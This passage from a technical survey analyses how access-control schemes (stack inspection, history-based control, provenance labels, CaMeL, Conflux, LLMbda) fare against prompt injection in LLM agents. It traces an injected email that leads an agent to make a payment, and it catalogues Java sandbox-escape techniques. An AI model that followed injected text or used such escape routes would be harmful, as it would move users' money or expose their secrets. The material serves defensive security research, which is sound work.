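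Whether a payment with a receipt callback succeeds depends on whether the tool fetches the key before or after calling the model's callback. If it calls the callback first, H drops to {net} and the payment fails. If it fetches the key first, the payment succeeds, but the next payment in the same thread fails unless something restores "pay". Moving the model's code to a separate thread doesn't avoid this, because a new thread starts with its parent's current rights and Abadi and Fournet intersect the rights of two threads when they join.

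Ordinary stack inspection could achieve a similar effect if the model's program passed the account number to a function instead of returning it. The runtime would supply that function, and the rest of the payment would happen inside the call, so the model's frame would still be on the stack when the test ran. Abadi and Fournet consider this impractical except perhaps for a few sensitive interfaces. It would also bring back the original difficulty, since the payment would fail without a grant.

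If an operator wants a loss of rights to be permanent, a policy can forbid code from ever restoring certain rights. Abadi and Fournet use this to build a simple Chinese Wall, a rule that a program with access to two companies' code may use only one company's. An agent's operator could similarly permanently bar a thread from using the email key once the thread has run model-written code.

History-based control can itself leak information. Banerjee and Naumann describe a program that calls a method lacking some permission p only if a secret condition is true. Later code tests for p, and if p is gone, the condition must have been true. Suppose a runtime executes a model-written program only for customers whose balance is above a limit. Any code that runs afterwards could learn something about the balance by testing for "pay". Stack inspection doesn't have this leak, because it restores the old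 rights when the call returns. Banerjee and Naumann propose a static analysis that rejects such programs before they run.

### Authorized code that history-based control refuses

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann objected in *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007) that history-based control also blocks harmless code. In their example, a class F may write to any file and a class G has no permissions. F calls a method of G that prints "The program has started". F then opens `passwords.txt` for writing, using a file name hard-coded in F. G has no influence on the file or its name, but the test fails because G has run.

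If the programmer swaps the two steps, the program works. Pistoia and colleagues point out that such an error could stay hidden until someone runs the components in the wrong order.

Abadi and Fournet expected few problems of this kind because existing libraries rarely called less trusted code. But when an agent writes its actions as programs, its runtime may call model-written code at every step. After the first program has run, every later use of the payment or email key needs an Accept or a Grant. Developers would have to write many of these, and each is only as safe as the check that goes with it.

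Bartoletti and colleagues narrow the problem by limiting the scope of policies. In their calculus, a policy applies only while a particular block of code runs, but it takes into account everything that happened before the block. For example, a user may forbid applets to write to the disk, and the browser can still write a log entry after the applet has finished. The policies restrict sequences of events, such as connecting to the network after reading a file, and an analysis can establish before a program starts that it will never violate a policy. This would help with model-written programs that might otherwise stop halfway through a task. But a limited scope doesn't help in Case 3 if the payment policy lapses before the runtime uses the account number.

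### Labels that stay on values

A more precise method has to distinguish the message that G printed from the account number that the model's program returned. Fournet and Gordon had already explored this in 2002 by changing what happens to a frame when its code finishes. In their strictest variant, the frame stays attached to the value that the code returns. When trusted code passes the value v with frame R to a function f, the frame expands to cover the whole call:

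f R[v] → R[f v]

Applying this to `foolishDisplayFile` turns `displayFile Applet["secrets"]` into `Applet[displayFile "secrets"]`, the direct call that stack inspection already refuses. In Case 3, the call to the payment tool likewise ends up inside a frame that holds only "net", so `get_secret` refuses to return the key.

The strictest variant would still refuse Pistoia and colleagues' harmless program. Fournet and Gordon's calculus represents "do this, then that" as passing the result of the first step to a function that ignores it. The frame around G's code therefore expands to cover the file operation too, although the operation doesn't use G's result. (Abadi and Fournet describe their own method as roughly an elaboration of one of these variants, concentrating on transfers of control.)

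Fournet and Gordon also define two milder, roughly equivalent variants, in which the frame stays with the value but takes effect only where the program uses the value. If the value is a function, the frame applies when somebody calls it. This stops the `fileHandler` attack, because the closure comes back from the applet with an Applet frame, and D drops to {screenIO} when `main` calls it. It doesn't stop `foolishDisplayFile`, because `readFile` tests for fileIO before it uses the file name, when the frame on the name hasn't yet affected D. An agent runtime built this way would refuse a prepared payment that a model-written program returned as a closure, but it would accept an account number from the same program.

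Each approach has a theorem. As before, U is the largest set of permissions that untrusted code may hold, and every dangerous operation must be guarded by a test for some permission outside U.

Theorem 7 shows that, under the strictest variant, a program does something dangerous if and only if it would still do so with all code labelled U replaced by a trivial value and the frames left in place. This holds however trusted code uses the untrusted result. Theorem 6, the counterpart for ordinary stack inspection, applies only when trusted code discards that result.

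Theorem 8 covers the milder variants and holds in only one direction. If the original program does something dangerous, so does the program with the untrusted code replaced. The reverse can fail, because untrusted code that loops forever may prevent a later dangerous operation. The theorem also treats a dangerous operation as a single event with no arguments. If `foolishDisplayFile` would have read some file anyway, the theorem still holds even though the applet chose which one. Likewise, if a payment would have been made anyway, the theorem doesn't rule out untrusted code choosing the payee.

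Both theorems leave out grants, so neither covers a payment tool that uses one. The variants were purely theoretical when Fournet and Gordon published them. Fournet and Gordon expected the strictest one to be much harder to combine with Java's approach, which walks the stack only when a test occurs, because the runtime would have to save the security context and attach it to every value. An implementation that already passes the permissions along with each call could adapt more easily.

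### Checking the stack and the values together

Pistoia and colleagues combine labels on values with ordinary stack inspection, and call the result information-based access control. Each label is a set of permissions. A constant gets the permissions of the code that contains it, and a value computed from two others gets the permissions they have in common. When code stores a value in a variable, the runtime also removes from the value's label any permissions that the code lacks. At a security test, the system inspects the stack as usual, including any grants, and also checks that every value the protected operation reads has the needed permission.

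Their main example resembles `foolishDisplayFile`. Class A may write to any file, class B has no permissions, and A asks B for the name of the file to write. B returns "passwords.txt". When A opens the file, the stack contains only A and system code, so stack inspection succeeds. But the file name's label is the empty set because the name came from B, so the second part of the test fails and A can't open the file.

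In the program with F and G, the file name comes from F and has F's permissions, so both parts of the test succeed. Pistoia and colleagues also consider a trusted class that uses a grant to open a log file, while any caller can change the variable holding the file's name. An untrusted caller changes it to "passwords.txt". The grant satisfies the stack check but leaves the label on the name unchanged, so the operation fails. The three methods compare as follows:

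| Program | Stack inspection | History | Stack and value labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A writes to a file that untrusted B named | allows | refuses | refuses |
| G prints a message, then F writes to a file F named | allows | refuses | allows |
| Trusted code uses a grant to open a file that its untrusted caller named | allows | allows | refuses |

They found the same kind of flaw in Eclipse, a widely used programming environment. One Eclipse component used a grant to read a system property whose name depended on a value from another component, which had no permission to read the property. Ordinary stack inspection couldn't detect this, because the other component wasn't on the stack during the read. Removing the grant wouldn't have helped.

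Pistoia and colleagues prove a noninterference theorem for their method. If a program finishes and the final test on its trusted output succeeds, changing the untrusted inputs could not have changed that output. The proof is for a small language, and the published version leaves out objects stored in shared memory.

This precision requires the runtime to keep a label on every value and update it whenever the program computes or stores something. The runtime must also track decisions. Suppose a payment script starts with a supplier's old account number and replaces it only if a flag from the model's program is true. If the flag is false, the script never assigns a new number, but the flag has still determined who gets paid. The label on the account number therefore has to shrink whether the flag is true or false. To do this when the branch is skipped, the system must analyze the code that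 didn't run to find which variables it would have changed.

An entirely static version would avoid the run-time labels and find every violation, but it could also report violations that aren't there. A more precise analysis could be too slow for large programs. When Pistoia and colleagues published, they had implemented only the part that looks for untrusted values inside grants.

In Case 3, the position of the test also matters. The model's program returns an account number labelled {net}, and the runtime passes it to the payment tool, which calls `get_secret("PAYMENT_KEY")`. `get_secret` reads only the key's name, which the tool's author wrote, so both parts of the test succeed and the tool gets the key. The account number's label has an effect only if the developer adds another test to the operation that sends the payment, requiring "pay" on the payee and the amount. Fournet and Gordon's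 strictest variant and history-based control would both have prevented the tool from getting the key.

With that extra test, the system refuses every payment to an account number that model-written code produced, even if the runtime has checked the number against a list of suppliers. Labels in this system can only lose permissions, and Pistoia and colleagues leave controlled exceptions to future work. For Eclipse, they suggest developers either correct the code or give the other component the missing permission. Giving model-written code the "pay" permission would let it fetch the key directly, as in Case 2.

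A usable agent would need a way to approve one value without giving permissions to the code that produced it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a language for LLM agents with a construct called `endorse`, which marks a particular value as trusted. A machine-checked proof shows that endorsing a value doesn't weaken the separate protection for secret data. The language's labels descend from the same 1996 work as those in Fournet and Gordon's strictest variant. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps both labels on data and a log of past events, and can check both before a tool call.

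## Why injected text passes a stack check

In Case 1, an outsider's email about a supplier's new bank account leads the model to request a payment. The outsider and the model both contribute only text. Stack inspection attaches permissions to code, so their text doesn't change the permissions in force.

### From the email to the payment key

The request gets to the key as follows:

1. The operator's mail tool fetches the email and returns it as a string. A loader puts frames around function bodies, and a string has no body to run, so the email never has a frame.
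2. The mail tool's frame leaves the stack, and D, the set of permissions in force, goes back to {pay, mail, net}.
3. The runtime sends the string to the model together with the user's request. The model's reply comes back as another string, which is an ordinary returned value.
4. The runtime finds the name `pay_invoice` in the reply, with a payee and an amount, and calls the payment tool. D becomes {pay, net}.
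5. The tool calls `get_secret("PAYMENT_KEY")`. The stack holds only the runtime, the tool and `get_secret`. All of them have "pay", so the test succeeds.

This is an inference from Fournet and Gordon's rules, which they wrote with applets in mind. The attack resembles `foolishDisplayFile`, where trusted code opened a file whose name an applet had returned. Here, though, the function that returned the text was also trusted. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents' tool calls, notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text an attacker wrote, but it doesn't discuss stack frames.

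The attack needs no grant, so removing every grant from the payment tool doesn't help. An operator could instead run each of the model's requests inside a frame that holds only "net", as if the request were model-written code. That would block the injected payment, but it would also block every payment the user had asked for, and a grant in the tool would let all of them through again. A payment requested by the user and one prompted by the email produce the same frames in the same order, so no policy based only on frames can allow one and refuse the other.

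Checking the user's permissions doesn't separate them either. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one where the agent may access a resource but the authenticated user who started the task may not. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. In Case 1, the attacker is someone else and the user is allowed to make payments, so the check passes.

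Frames could carry the missing information if the runtime attached them to text, as Fournet and Gordon's strictest variant does with returned values. Suppose the runtime wraps the email in a frame that holds only "net", and M stands for the call to the model:

pay (M net[email]) → pay net[M email] → net[pay (M email)]

The frame spreads from the email to the model's reply and then to the payment, so `get_secret` denies access. Permissions now depend on what the email influenced. This requires someone to decide what the author of each piece of text may do.

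### Losing "pay" after reading an email

History-based access control, which keeps rights reduced after untrusted code returns, needs a similar change. In Abadi and Fournet's design, only running code reduces the rights. If the mail tool holds "mail" and "net", the task loses "pay" whenever the tool runs, even if the inbox is empty. If the mail tool holds every permission, the task loses nothing, no matter who wrote the email. To handle Case 1, the runtime must reduce the task's rights to "net" as soon as it accepts an outsider's text.

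The table traces this rule. It assumes that the payment tool has no unconditional grant of "pay", which would cancel the loss.

| Step | Stack inspection | Untrusted reads reduce rights | The same, with user approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime starts | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net | pay, mail, net |
| Runtime receives the email | pay, mail, net | net | net |
| Model requests a payment | pay, mail, net | net | net |
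| User approves this payment | (none) | (none) | pay, net |
| Tool calls `get_secret` | pay, net | net | pay, net |
| Test for "pay" | passes | fails | passes |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a theorem about rules of this kind, which Dongol calls fences. A trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. While carrying out the plan, the model may obey an instruction it has read and make an extra tool call, which a monitor allows or denies. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys injected text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell two values of the user's data apart, the attacker could also tell them apart with the reference agent, possibly using a different email.

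The theorem covers a monitor that responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection can call. With this monitor, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who observes the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injection causes at most one call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol checked the proof in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant.

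An agent has to give up its tool for sending messages early. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and then gives up the tool, so an injection can send a message before the tool is gone. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injection can still send whatever was already in memory.

Dongol's theorem covers leaks. It doesn't cover hijacking, where an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything, or agents whose model chooses every call. The payment to a stranger in Case 1 is a hijack, so the theorem doesn't directly apply, although a monitor that denies all payments after the email will deny this one too.

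The monitor will also block payment of a genuine invoice that arrives by email. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't pay the invoice either. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by this definition.

### Who can restore the permission

The model can't safely restore "pay", because the email may have influenced anything the model writes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) treats the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent. It includes the channel for user approvals in the trusted part of the system. The strongest attacker in the paper controls the model completely and can spam the user with approval requests.

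The protection depends on what exactly the user approves. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, and her approval permits the next message whatever it contains. If the model follows the email's instructions just after she approves, it can send her private data, which uses up the approval and makes her own reply fail. If her approval covers only the exact message, the injected call can send nothing except the reply she approved. A timing leak remains, since an attacker may notice that the reply went out a step early. For a payment, the user would have to approve the account number and the amount, but this still won't help a user who believes the email about the new bank account.

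The runtime could also restore "pay" when it starts a fresh session with the model. Dongol requires the new session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, so no memory store may carry the email over. A loop that handles one email after another causes a leak if it restores the sending tool while an old email is still in the model's context.

Moving the decision outside the model may not be enough if the code that decides still relies on the model's text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which only host code can create permissions, and a deployment can treat a user's approval as a new grant. Some attacks still succeeded because injected text influenced a subtask the model wrote, and the host side then selected the permission the attacker wanted. *Agenra* forbids the agent to issue approvals or change the policy, but enforces this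 through the identity of Python objects in one process. That doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so model-written code in the same process might get around these restrictions.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives permissions from the authenticated request alone, with limits on purpose, arguments, budget and expiry. Text from the model cannot create or widen a permission. This works well when the user names the payee, but a request to "pay the latest invoice" doesn't include the account number, so it has to come from another source.

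### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced the action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a rule that uses the permissions an organisation has already given its members. A principal, in their definition, is a user or another agent that can author information. For an execution e and an action a, the decision context DC(e, a) is the set of principals whose recorded information reached the action or the arguments that carry authority. With P(u, a) meaning that principal u may perform a, the rule is:

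permit a only if DC(e, a) is known and non-empty, and P(u, a) holds for every u in DC(e, a)

Like stack inspection, this takes the intersection of permissions, but across authors instead of stack frames. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt relate it to history-based access control and to Biba's low-water-mark rule from the 1970s, under which a program becomes less trusted after it reads less trusted data.

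In the main Conflux example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the remediation status from Ben's report. Ava's request determines the tool and the record, and Ben's report supplies only the status. After the agent reads the report, both people have influenced the update, so both need permission to make it. If Ben lacks permission, Conflux refuses the update even if his report is accurate. If both have permission, Conflux allows the update, which a rule against all arguments taken from data would block.

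In Case 1, the email's author joins the decision context and has no permission to make payments, so Conflux refuses the payment without having to recognise the email as an attack. But it would also refuse to pay a genuine invoice, because the supplier wrote the account number and has no permission to make payments from the customer's account.

Conflux can sometimes avoid a refusal by changing the order of reads. If Ava's action doesn't need Ben's document, the agent can perform the action first and read the document afterwards. Reordering doesn't help when one action, such as paying an invoice, needs information from both people. Ava could in principle delegate a permission to Ben for one action, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have specified delegation only in finite models, and their runtime rule denies it.

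#### Why the model can't make the decision alone

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that a defence can't do this job with model-level information alone, meaning the model's probabilities, its hidden states, its refusals or its judgement that some text is an instruction. Take two runs with the same user request and the same text in the model's context. In one run, an authorised colleague wrote the document that calls for the action. In the other, an attacker wrote the identical document. A deterministic rule that uses only the request and model-level information has the same input both times, so it must give the same answer. If it allows the action, the attacker succeeds, and if it refuses, it blocks the colleague. (A rule that refuses everything is safe, so the result really concerns rules that also let authorised actions through.)

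The same construction works against a stack check, even though stack frames are outside the model. Suppose the email about the new account is the same in both runs, but a colleague with permission to pay wrote it in one and a stranger wrote it in the other. The frames are identical, so the check returns the same result. To distinguish the runs, the system needs a record of who wrote the email.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

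The confinement theorem says that no action goes ahead if a principal who influenced it lacks permission for it. It has five assumptions:

- **Mediation.** Every action in the rule's scope passes through the check, along with separate checks on matters such as read access and consent.
- **Accurate provenance.** The system records every input that influenced the action or the model's proposal, and who supplied it. This includes inputs that led the model to choose a particular tool. A new document keeps the authors of its sources.
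- **Conformance.** The program really applies the intersection rule.
- **Binding.** Just before the action, the system repeats the decision and confirms that the action is the one it approved. The policy can't change between this recheck and the action, or the action fails.
- **A known context.** The decision context has at least one principal and no unknown ones.

The proof goes through the run event by event. Reading can only add authors, so permissions can only shrink. An action passes only if every recorded author is allowed to perform it, and accurate provenance ensures that the recorded authors include everyone who influenced the action.

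Accurate provenance is the hardest of these to achieve. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the decision context no longer includes the attacker. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also describe a gateway that forwards a trusted person's message and blocks a conflicting one from someone else. The gateway has influenced the model, but provenance lists only the author of the message that arrived.

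Even with perfect records, permission covers a kind of action and doesn't guarantee that the recipient or amount is safe. A dishonest colleague who is allowed to make payments could still redirect one by email. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how useful an agent remains under their rule. Their runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read, involved only reading, so they couldn't show whether Conflux stops harmful actions or how many useful ones it blocks.

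### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model makes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data without access to tools. The plan is a program run by a custom interpreter, which tracks where each value came from and applies security policies before each tool call.

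When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the program contains no payment, and the email can't add one. But if the user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice, the program includes a payment, and the quarantined model extracts the account number from the email. The interpreter still has a record that the number came from the email, so a policy can block its use. The operator then has the same difficulty as in Case 3, where the account number came from a model-written program.

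Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. Planning in advance was enough to stop most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan would never contain. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs across two models, and with the policies on, they succeeded in none of 588. But turning the policies on reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.2 completed when there was no attack from 32 to 18 out of 48.

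Two of the five successes came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that called the matching tool for each instruction in the file. The file's text could then determine which tools the program called, although the planner had never read it.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports the latest results for CaMeL, from tests on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. Attacks on agents using CaMeL succeeded in 20 of 13,935 episodes, compared with 2,322 for undefended agents, and 17 of the 20 were on a single model. When there was no attack, agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks, while undefended agents completed 59.4%. CaMeL also used more tokens per episode, about 94,000 versus 28,000 for undefended agents.

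Some of this loss occurs because small models have trouble writing programs. For eight of the models, more than 15% of episodes ended without a runnable program, and for one model 68% did. Within the Gemma-4 family, this share fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. But better programming won't eliminate the loss entirely, because GPT-5.2 lost almost half its completed tasks when Garby and colleagues turned the policies on.

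### The LLMbda calculus: a label on the conversation

In the LLMbda calculus, the language for agents that Garby and colleagues designed, the conversation with the model has a label as well as every value. The label U means untrusted. When a program sends a message to the model, the conversation's label becomes the union of its old label and the message's label. When the model replies, the program handles the reply, including any code in it, under the conversation's label. For the email in Case 1:

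{} → send the email, labelled {U} → {} ∪ {U} = {U} → the reply has the label {U}

A payment request in that reply also has the label U, and the payment function can contain an `assert` that refuses it. The calculus assumes that anything in the conversation may have influenced anything in the reply, so nobody has to determine whether the email actually affected the request.

Under that assumption, one email also makes all later replies in the conversation untrusted. A program can avoid this by using `fork` and `clear` to read the email in a temporary, empty conversation and bring back only a labelled answer, so the main conversation stays trusted. CaMeL builds this separation into its architecture, while in LLMbda the programmer decides where to use it.

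Garby and colleagues prove a noninterference theorem for every program in the calculus that doesn't use `endorse`, the construct that marks a value as trusted. In these programs, changing the untrusted inputs can't change a result that lacks the label U, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem also covers programs that the model writes during the task.

The paper's agent, Randori, has the model write a plan and test it on simulated data before running it for real. The plan may contain `endorse`, but the model writes the plan before any real outside data can influence it. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models.

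In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking `endorse` stops the attack, but it also stops the legitimate version of the task. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, blocking it reduced completed runs from 36 to 30. A user who lets a document decide whom to pay has already authorised it to influence the payment, and labels can't show whether its contents are genuine.

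### When a label is missing

The systems differ in what they label and in what happens when nobody has supplied a label:

| System | What has a label | Where the label comes from | If the label is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack inspection | Each function | The loader, from the code's origin | Depends on the implementation |
| Conflux | Each data object, with its set of authors | Records of who wrote it | Conflux refuses the action |
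| CaMeL | Each value in the plan | The interpreter, from the value's source | The value may count as trusted |
| LLMbda | Each value and the conversation | The developer, who labels data sources | The value counts as trusted and public |

If the operator installs a new mail tool and forgets to label its output, LLMbda treats the email as trusted and the payment goes through, which doesn't contradict the theorem. Conflux treats the whole context as unknown because the email's author is unknown, so every later action that depends on that context fails until somebody fixes the records.

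Programs can also lose labels as they process data. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated the result as trusted when an untrusted value was inserted into fixed text. A program that built a payment instruction this way would lose the record that the account number came from an email. Li and colleagues' proofs cover only the paths of influence that their system represents.

A refused request can influence what an agent does next, even though it returns no data to label. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected password file because of injected text. The system refuses, but the wording of the refusal may reveal that the file exists, and the agent can then email that fact to the attacker. A system that labels only returned data does not flag the email, because no part of the file has reached the model.

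Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. ARM can't observe the model's reasoning, so this is a guess based on timing and can flag harmless calls. A refusal from `get_secret` can also reveal information. If the error for a forbidden key differs from the error for a nonexistent key, the errors can reveal to a model under an attacker's influence which secrets the runtime holds, even if the model obtains none.

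## Reported bypasses of stack inspection in Java and .NET

Injected text gets past a stack check without running any code of its own. In Case 2, an attacker may have more options, because model-written code runs inside the agent's process and can call any function it finds there. Java applets were in that position for years. Browsers downloaded them from strangers' websites and ran them in a sandbox that combined more than a dozen security mechanisms, including stack inspection, and attackers found many ways to escape it.

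### Sixty-one working exploits

Holzinger, Triller and colleagues gathered 87 publicly available Java exploits for *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016). Of these, 52 came from the research company Security Explorations, 22 from the attack toolkit Metasploit, and the rest from smaller online collections. The exploited flaws that are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, have entries dated from 2003 to 2013.

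To test a sandbox escape, the researchers turned on Java's default security manager (the object that runs the permission checks), ran the exploit, and checked whether the manager was still there. They tested the other exploits by hand. They discarded the ones they couldn't get to work, cut the rest down to the essential lines and merged duplicates, which left 61 exploits.

Of these, 56 broke out of the sandbox completely, often by removing the security manager. Three leaked information and two were denial-of-service attacks. A comparable breakout in an agent runtime would expose both the email key and the payment key.

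The researchers identified nine weaknesses, each of which at least a tenth of the exploits used. Many exploits combined several.

| Weakness | Exploits using it, out of 61 |
| --- | --- |
| Use of restricted classes, which Java reserves for its own library | 32 |
| Loading classes that the code shouldn't be able to load | 31 |
| Defining new classes with full permissions | 31 |
| Reaching private methods and fields through reflection | 28 |
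| Confused deputies in Java's library | 22 |
| Methods that behave differently depending on their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Serialization errors and type confusion | 9 |
| Running an attacker's code with elevated permissions | 7 |

The sample leaves out attacks that stack inspection stopped, so we can't tell from these numbers how often the defence worked. More than half of the original exploits came from one company, and the shares in the table partly reflect what its researchers chose to look for.

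The flaws fall into three kinds: wrong labels, gaps in what the check covers, and ways to tamper with the check or go around it.

### Methods that check only the immediate caller

Fournet and Gordon's rule takes every caller into account, subject to grants, but many methods in Java's library looked at only one frame. In *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation* (2017), Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues call a method a "shortcut" if it skips its permission check when, for example, its immediate caller belongs to Java's own library. Java's developers added shortcuts for speed and convenience. Some related methods don't skip a check but still act with the immediate caller's rights. For example, `Class.forName`, which looks up a class by name, can load whatever its immediate caller can load.

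This is safe only if no library method passes on requests from untrusted code, and 22 of the 61 exploits used one that did. Nine of those 22 relied on the same mistake, in which a library method accepted another method and some arguments from its caller and invoked that method on its own object. Supplying the object doesn't restrict the caller to that object's methods, because Java ignores the object when it invokes a static method, which belongs to a class and needs no object. Untrusted code could therefore run any static method, including `Class.forName`, with a trusted library frame as the immediate caller.

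Java also sometimes misidentified the immediate caller. In four exploits, the attacker's code made its call through a method handle, and Java treated its own method-handle code as the caller.

An agent runtime could easily contain a similar deputy. Suppose `get_secret` checks only its immediate caller, and the runtime has a general function that runs any other function by name. If model-written code uses this function to run `get_secret`, the immediate caller is the runtime, so the check passes and `get_secret` returns the secret. Checking the full stack would reveal the model-written frame, and the call would be denied.

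The check fails here because it ignores frames that are still on the stack. Fournet and Gordon's `displayFile` example had already shown why checking one frame isn't enough. However, their theorems describe a rule that Java's library didn't consistently follow. Their model doesn't include shortcuts, which Holzinger and colleagues point out may invalidate its guarantees.

Oracle usually repaired the deputy and left `Class.forName` as it was. `ClassFinder`, a deputy added in Java 7, first tried to load a class with limited rights. If that raised a security error, it caught the error and tried again with its own full rights. Lerch (2016), in *On the Scalability of Static Program Analysis to Detect Vulnerabilities*, reports that Oracle fixed it by adding a check on the requested class's package. Repairs of this kind didn't always work. After Security Explorations reported a group of these flaws,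 the vendor released a fix, but three of four exploits worked again after slight changes.

.NET has a similar check called `LinkDemand`, which tests only the immediate caller. According to Reliable Software, careless use of `LinkDemand` or `Assert` allows a "luring attack", in which partly trusted code gets code with higher trust to act for it.

### Stacks that contain only trusted frames

Three exploits would also have beaten a full stack walk. They used trusted method chaining, in which the attacker gets a thread to run a sequence of trusted methods that together do what the attacker wants. For example, the attacker supplies a script as data, and a trusted class evaluates it later. By then the attacker's code isn't on the stack, so every permission check succeeds.

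This is another failure of coverage. Fournet and Gordon predicted it in 2002 with their `fileHandler` attack, eight years before CVE-2010-0840, the flaw that Holzinger and colleagues cite as the source of the name.

One proposal is to place the class that started a thread at the bottom of the new thread's stack, although when it was made it had not been tested to see whether it would break existing programs. It overlaps with Java's existing rule for new threads. Neither covers work that an attacker hands to a thread that trusted code started earlier, which can happen in an agent runtime with a queue and a fixed set of worker threads.

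### Grants that cover the caller's arguments

Another four exploits, all for IBM's version of Java, used a library class that made a grant and then called a method the attacker supplied, with arguments the attacker chose. The grant applied to the whole call.

*A survey of static analysis methods for identifying security vulnerabilities* (Pistoia, Chandra and colleagues, 2007) explains how to recognise dangerous arguments. Its example is a library function that takes a host, a port and a user name from its caller. Inside a grant, the function connects to that host and port and prints the user name. The user name is harmless because the function only prints it. The host and port are dangerous because they determine what the library does with its extra permission, so a caller with no network access can connect anywhere. The payee and the amount in the payment tool are dangerous for the same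 reason.

The remedy is to validate such values before the grant uses them, or to leave the operation outside the grant so that callers need the permission themselves. The survey also recommends moving harmless code out of grants and putting at most one sensitive operation in each.

A tool can help place grants, but it may suggest unsafe ones. IBM's MARCO analysis works out which permissions each part of a library needs and suggests where to place grants. For a function that opens a connection and records it in a log file, the basic analysis suggests grants for both operations. The grant for the log file is reasonable because the library's code sets the file's name, but the grant for the connection creates the flaw in the previous example. A similar tool, used to remove security errors from an agent, would probably suggest a grant around the payment.

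Here the check fails to cover the arguments. Theory anticipated this flaw as well, since Fournet and Gordon's security theorems exclude such grants.

Holzinger and colleagues compare these four exploits with the more than 20 that used implicit elevation, where trusted code gains rights without an explicit grant. They tentatively suggest that explicit grants are easier to control, which is plausible because a reviewer can search for the word `doPrivileged`. But the comparison doesn't account for how many explicit grants and caller-dependent calls the library contained. Implicit elevation may have led to more exploits partly because there were more opportunities for mistakes.

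### Reflection, restricted classes and false labels

Reflection lets a running program look up classes, methods and fields by name and use them. Java limits this by declaring some packages restricted, so that ordinary code can't load their classes. But code that obtains a restricted class can often use it without another permission check.

Of the 61 exploits, 32 used at least one restricted class. Most of those reached the class through the deputies described above. Reaching the class `SunToolkit` didn't require a flaw, because a public part of the library held an object whose parent class was `SunToolkit`, and any program could look up that parent class. Java's maintainers kept adding to the list of restricted packages, which grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 update of Java 8.

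Attackers wanted access to restricted classes mainly because some of them could define a new class with every permission. Of the 31 exploits that defined a fully privileged class, 22 used a restricted class to do it. The attacker's code then had the same label as Java's own library, so stack inspection allowed whatever it did.

The attacker first bypasses the check, and afterwards the label is wrong. An agent's developer could also mislabel code without an attacker being involved. If a trusted tool compiles a program the model wrote and the loader labels the result as the tool's own code, the program in Case 2 gets the payment key.

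The theory's assumptions ruled out these attacks. The fixes varied; for one group of seven faulty classes, according to Lerch, Oracle left the code unchanged and added their packages to the restricted list. Holzinger and colleagues would prefer to replace restricted packages with ordinary permission checks inside the sensitive classes.

They describe restricted classes as a capability-based design, because holding a reference is enough to use the class. The exploits are stronger evidence against combining capabilities with reflection than against Hardy's preference for capabilities. His argument depends on code getting references only when somebody hands them over, and in Java, reflection and careless library methods supplied references that nobody had meant to give. Python and JavaScript also have extensive reflection features.

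### Errors that switch the check off

Java kept its security manager in one private field, and the library skipped its permission checks if that field was null. The whole defence therefore depended on stopping untrusted code from writing to private fields.

Nine exploits used serialization errors, type confusion or both. Serialization turns an object into bytes that a program can later turn back into an object. An attacker can prepare bytes for an object that no program could normally build, for example one whose private fields already hold the attacker's values. In type confusion, Java treats an object of one type as if it were of another. Some exploits supplied a class that had the same fields as a system class but made them public, and Java then allowed access to the private fields of the real one.

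One exploit broke information hiding, Java's protection of private fields and methods, to edit saved permissions. This is particularly relevant to agents that keep permissions in a context variable, because saved permissions give no protection if untrusted code can edit them. The exploit first prepared a call that would remove the security manager. Java correctly saved the current permissions with the call, so the call would have failed. The exploit then reached the private field holding those permissions and replaced them with a set that allowed everything.

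These attacks tamper with the check, which the rules of stack inspection can't prevent. The proofs had assumed type safety, so stack inspection's dependence on it was no surprise. The individual errors had little in common, and Holzinger and colleagues saw no way to fix the problems in reflection without a redesign that would break older programs.

### Searching libraries for defects

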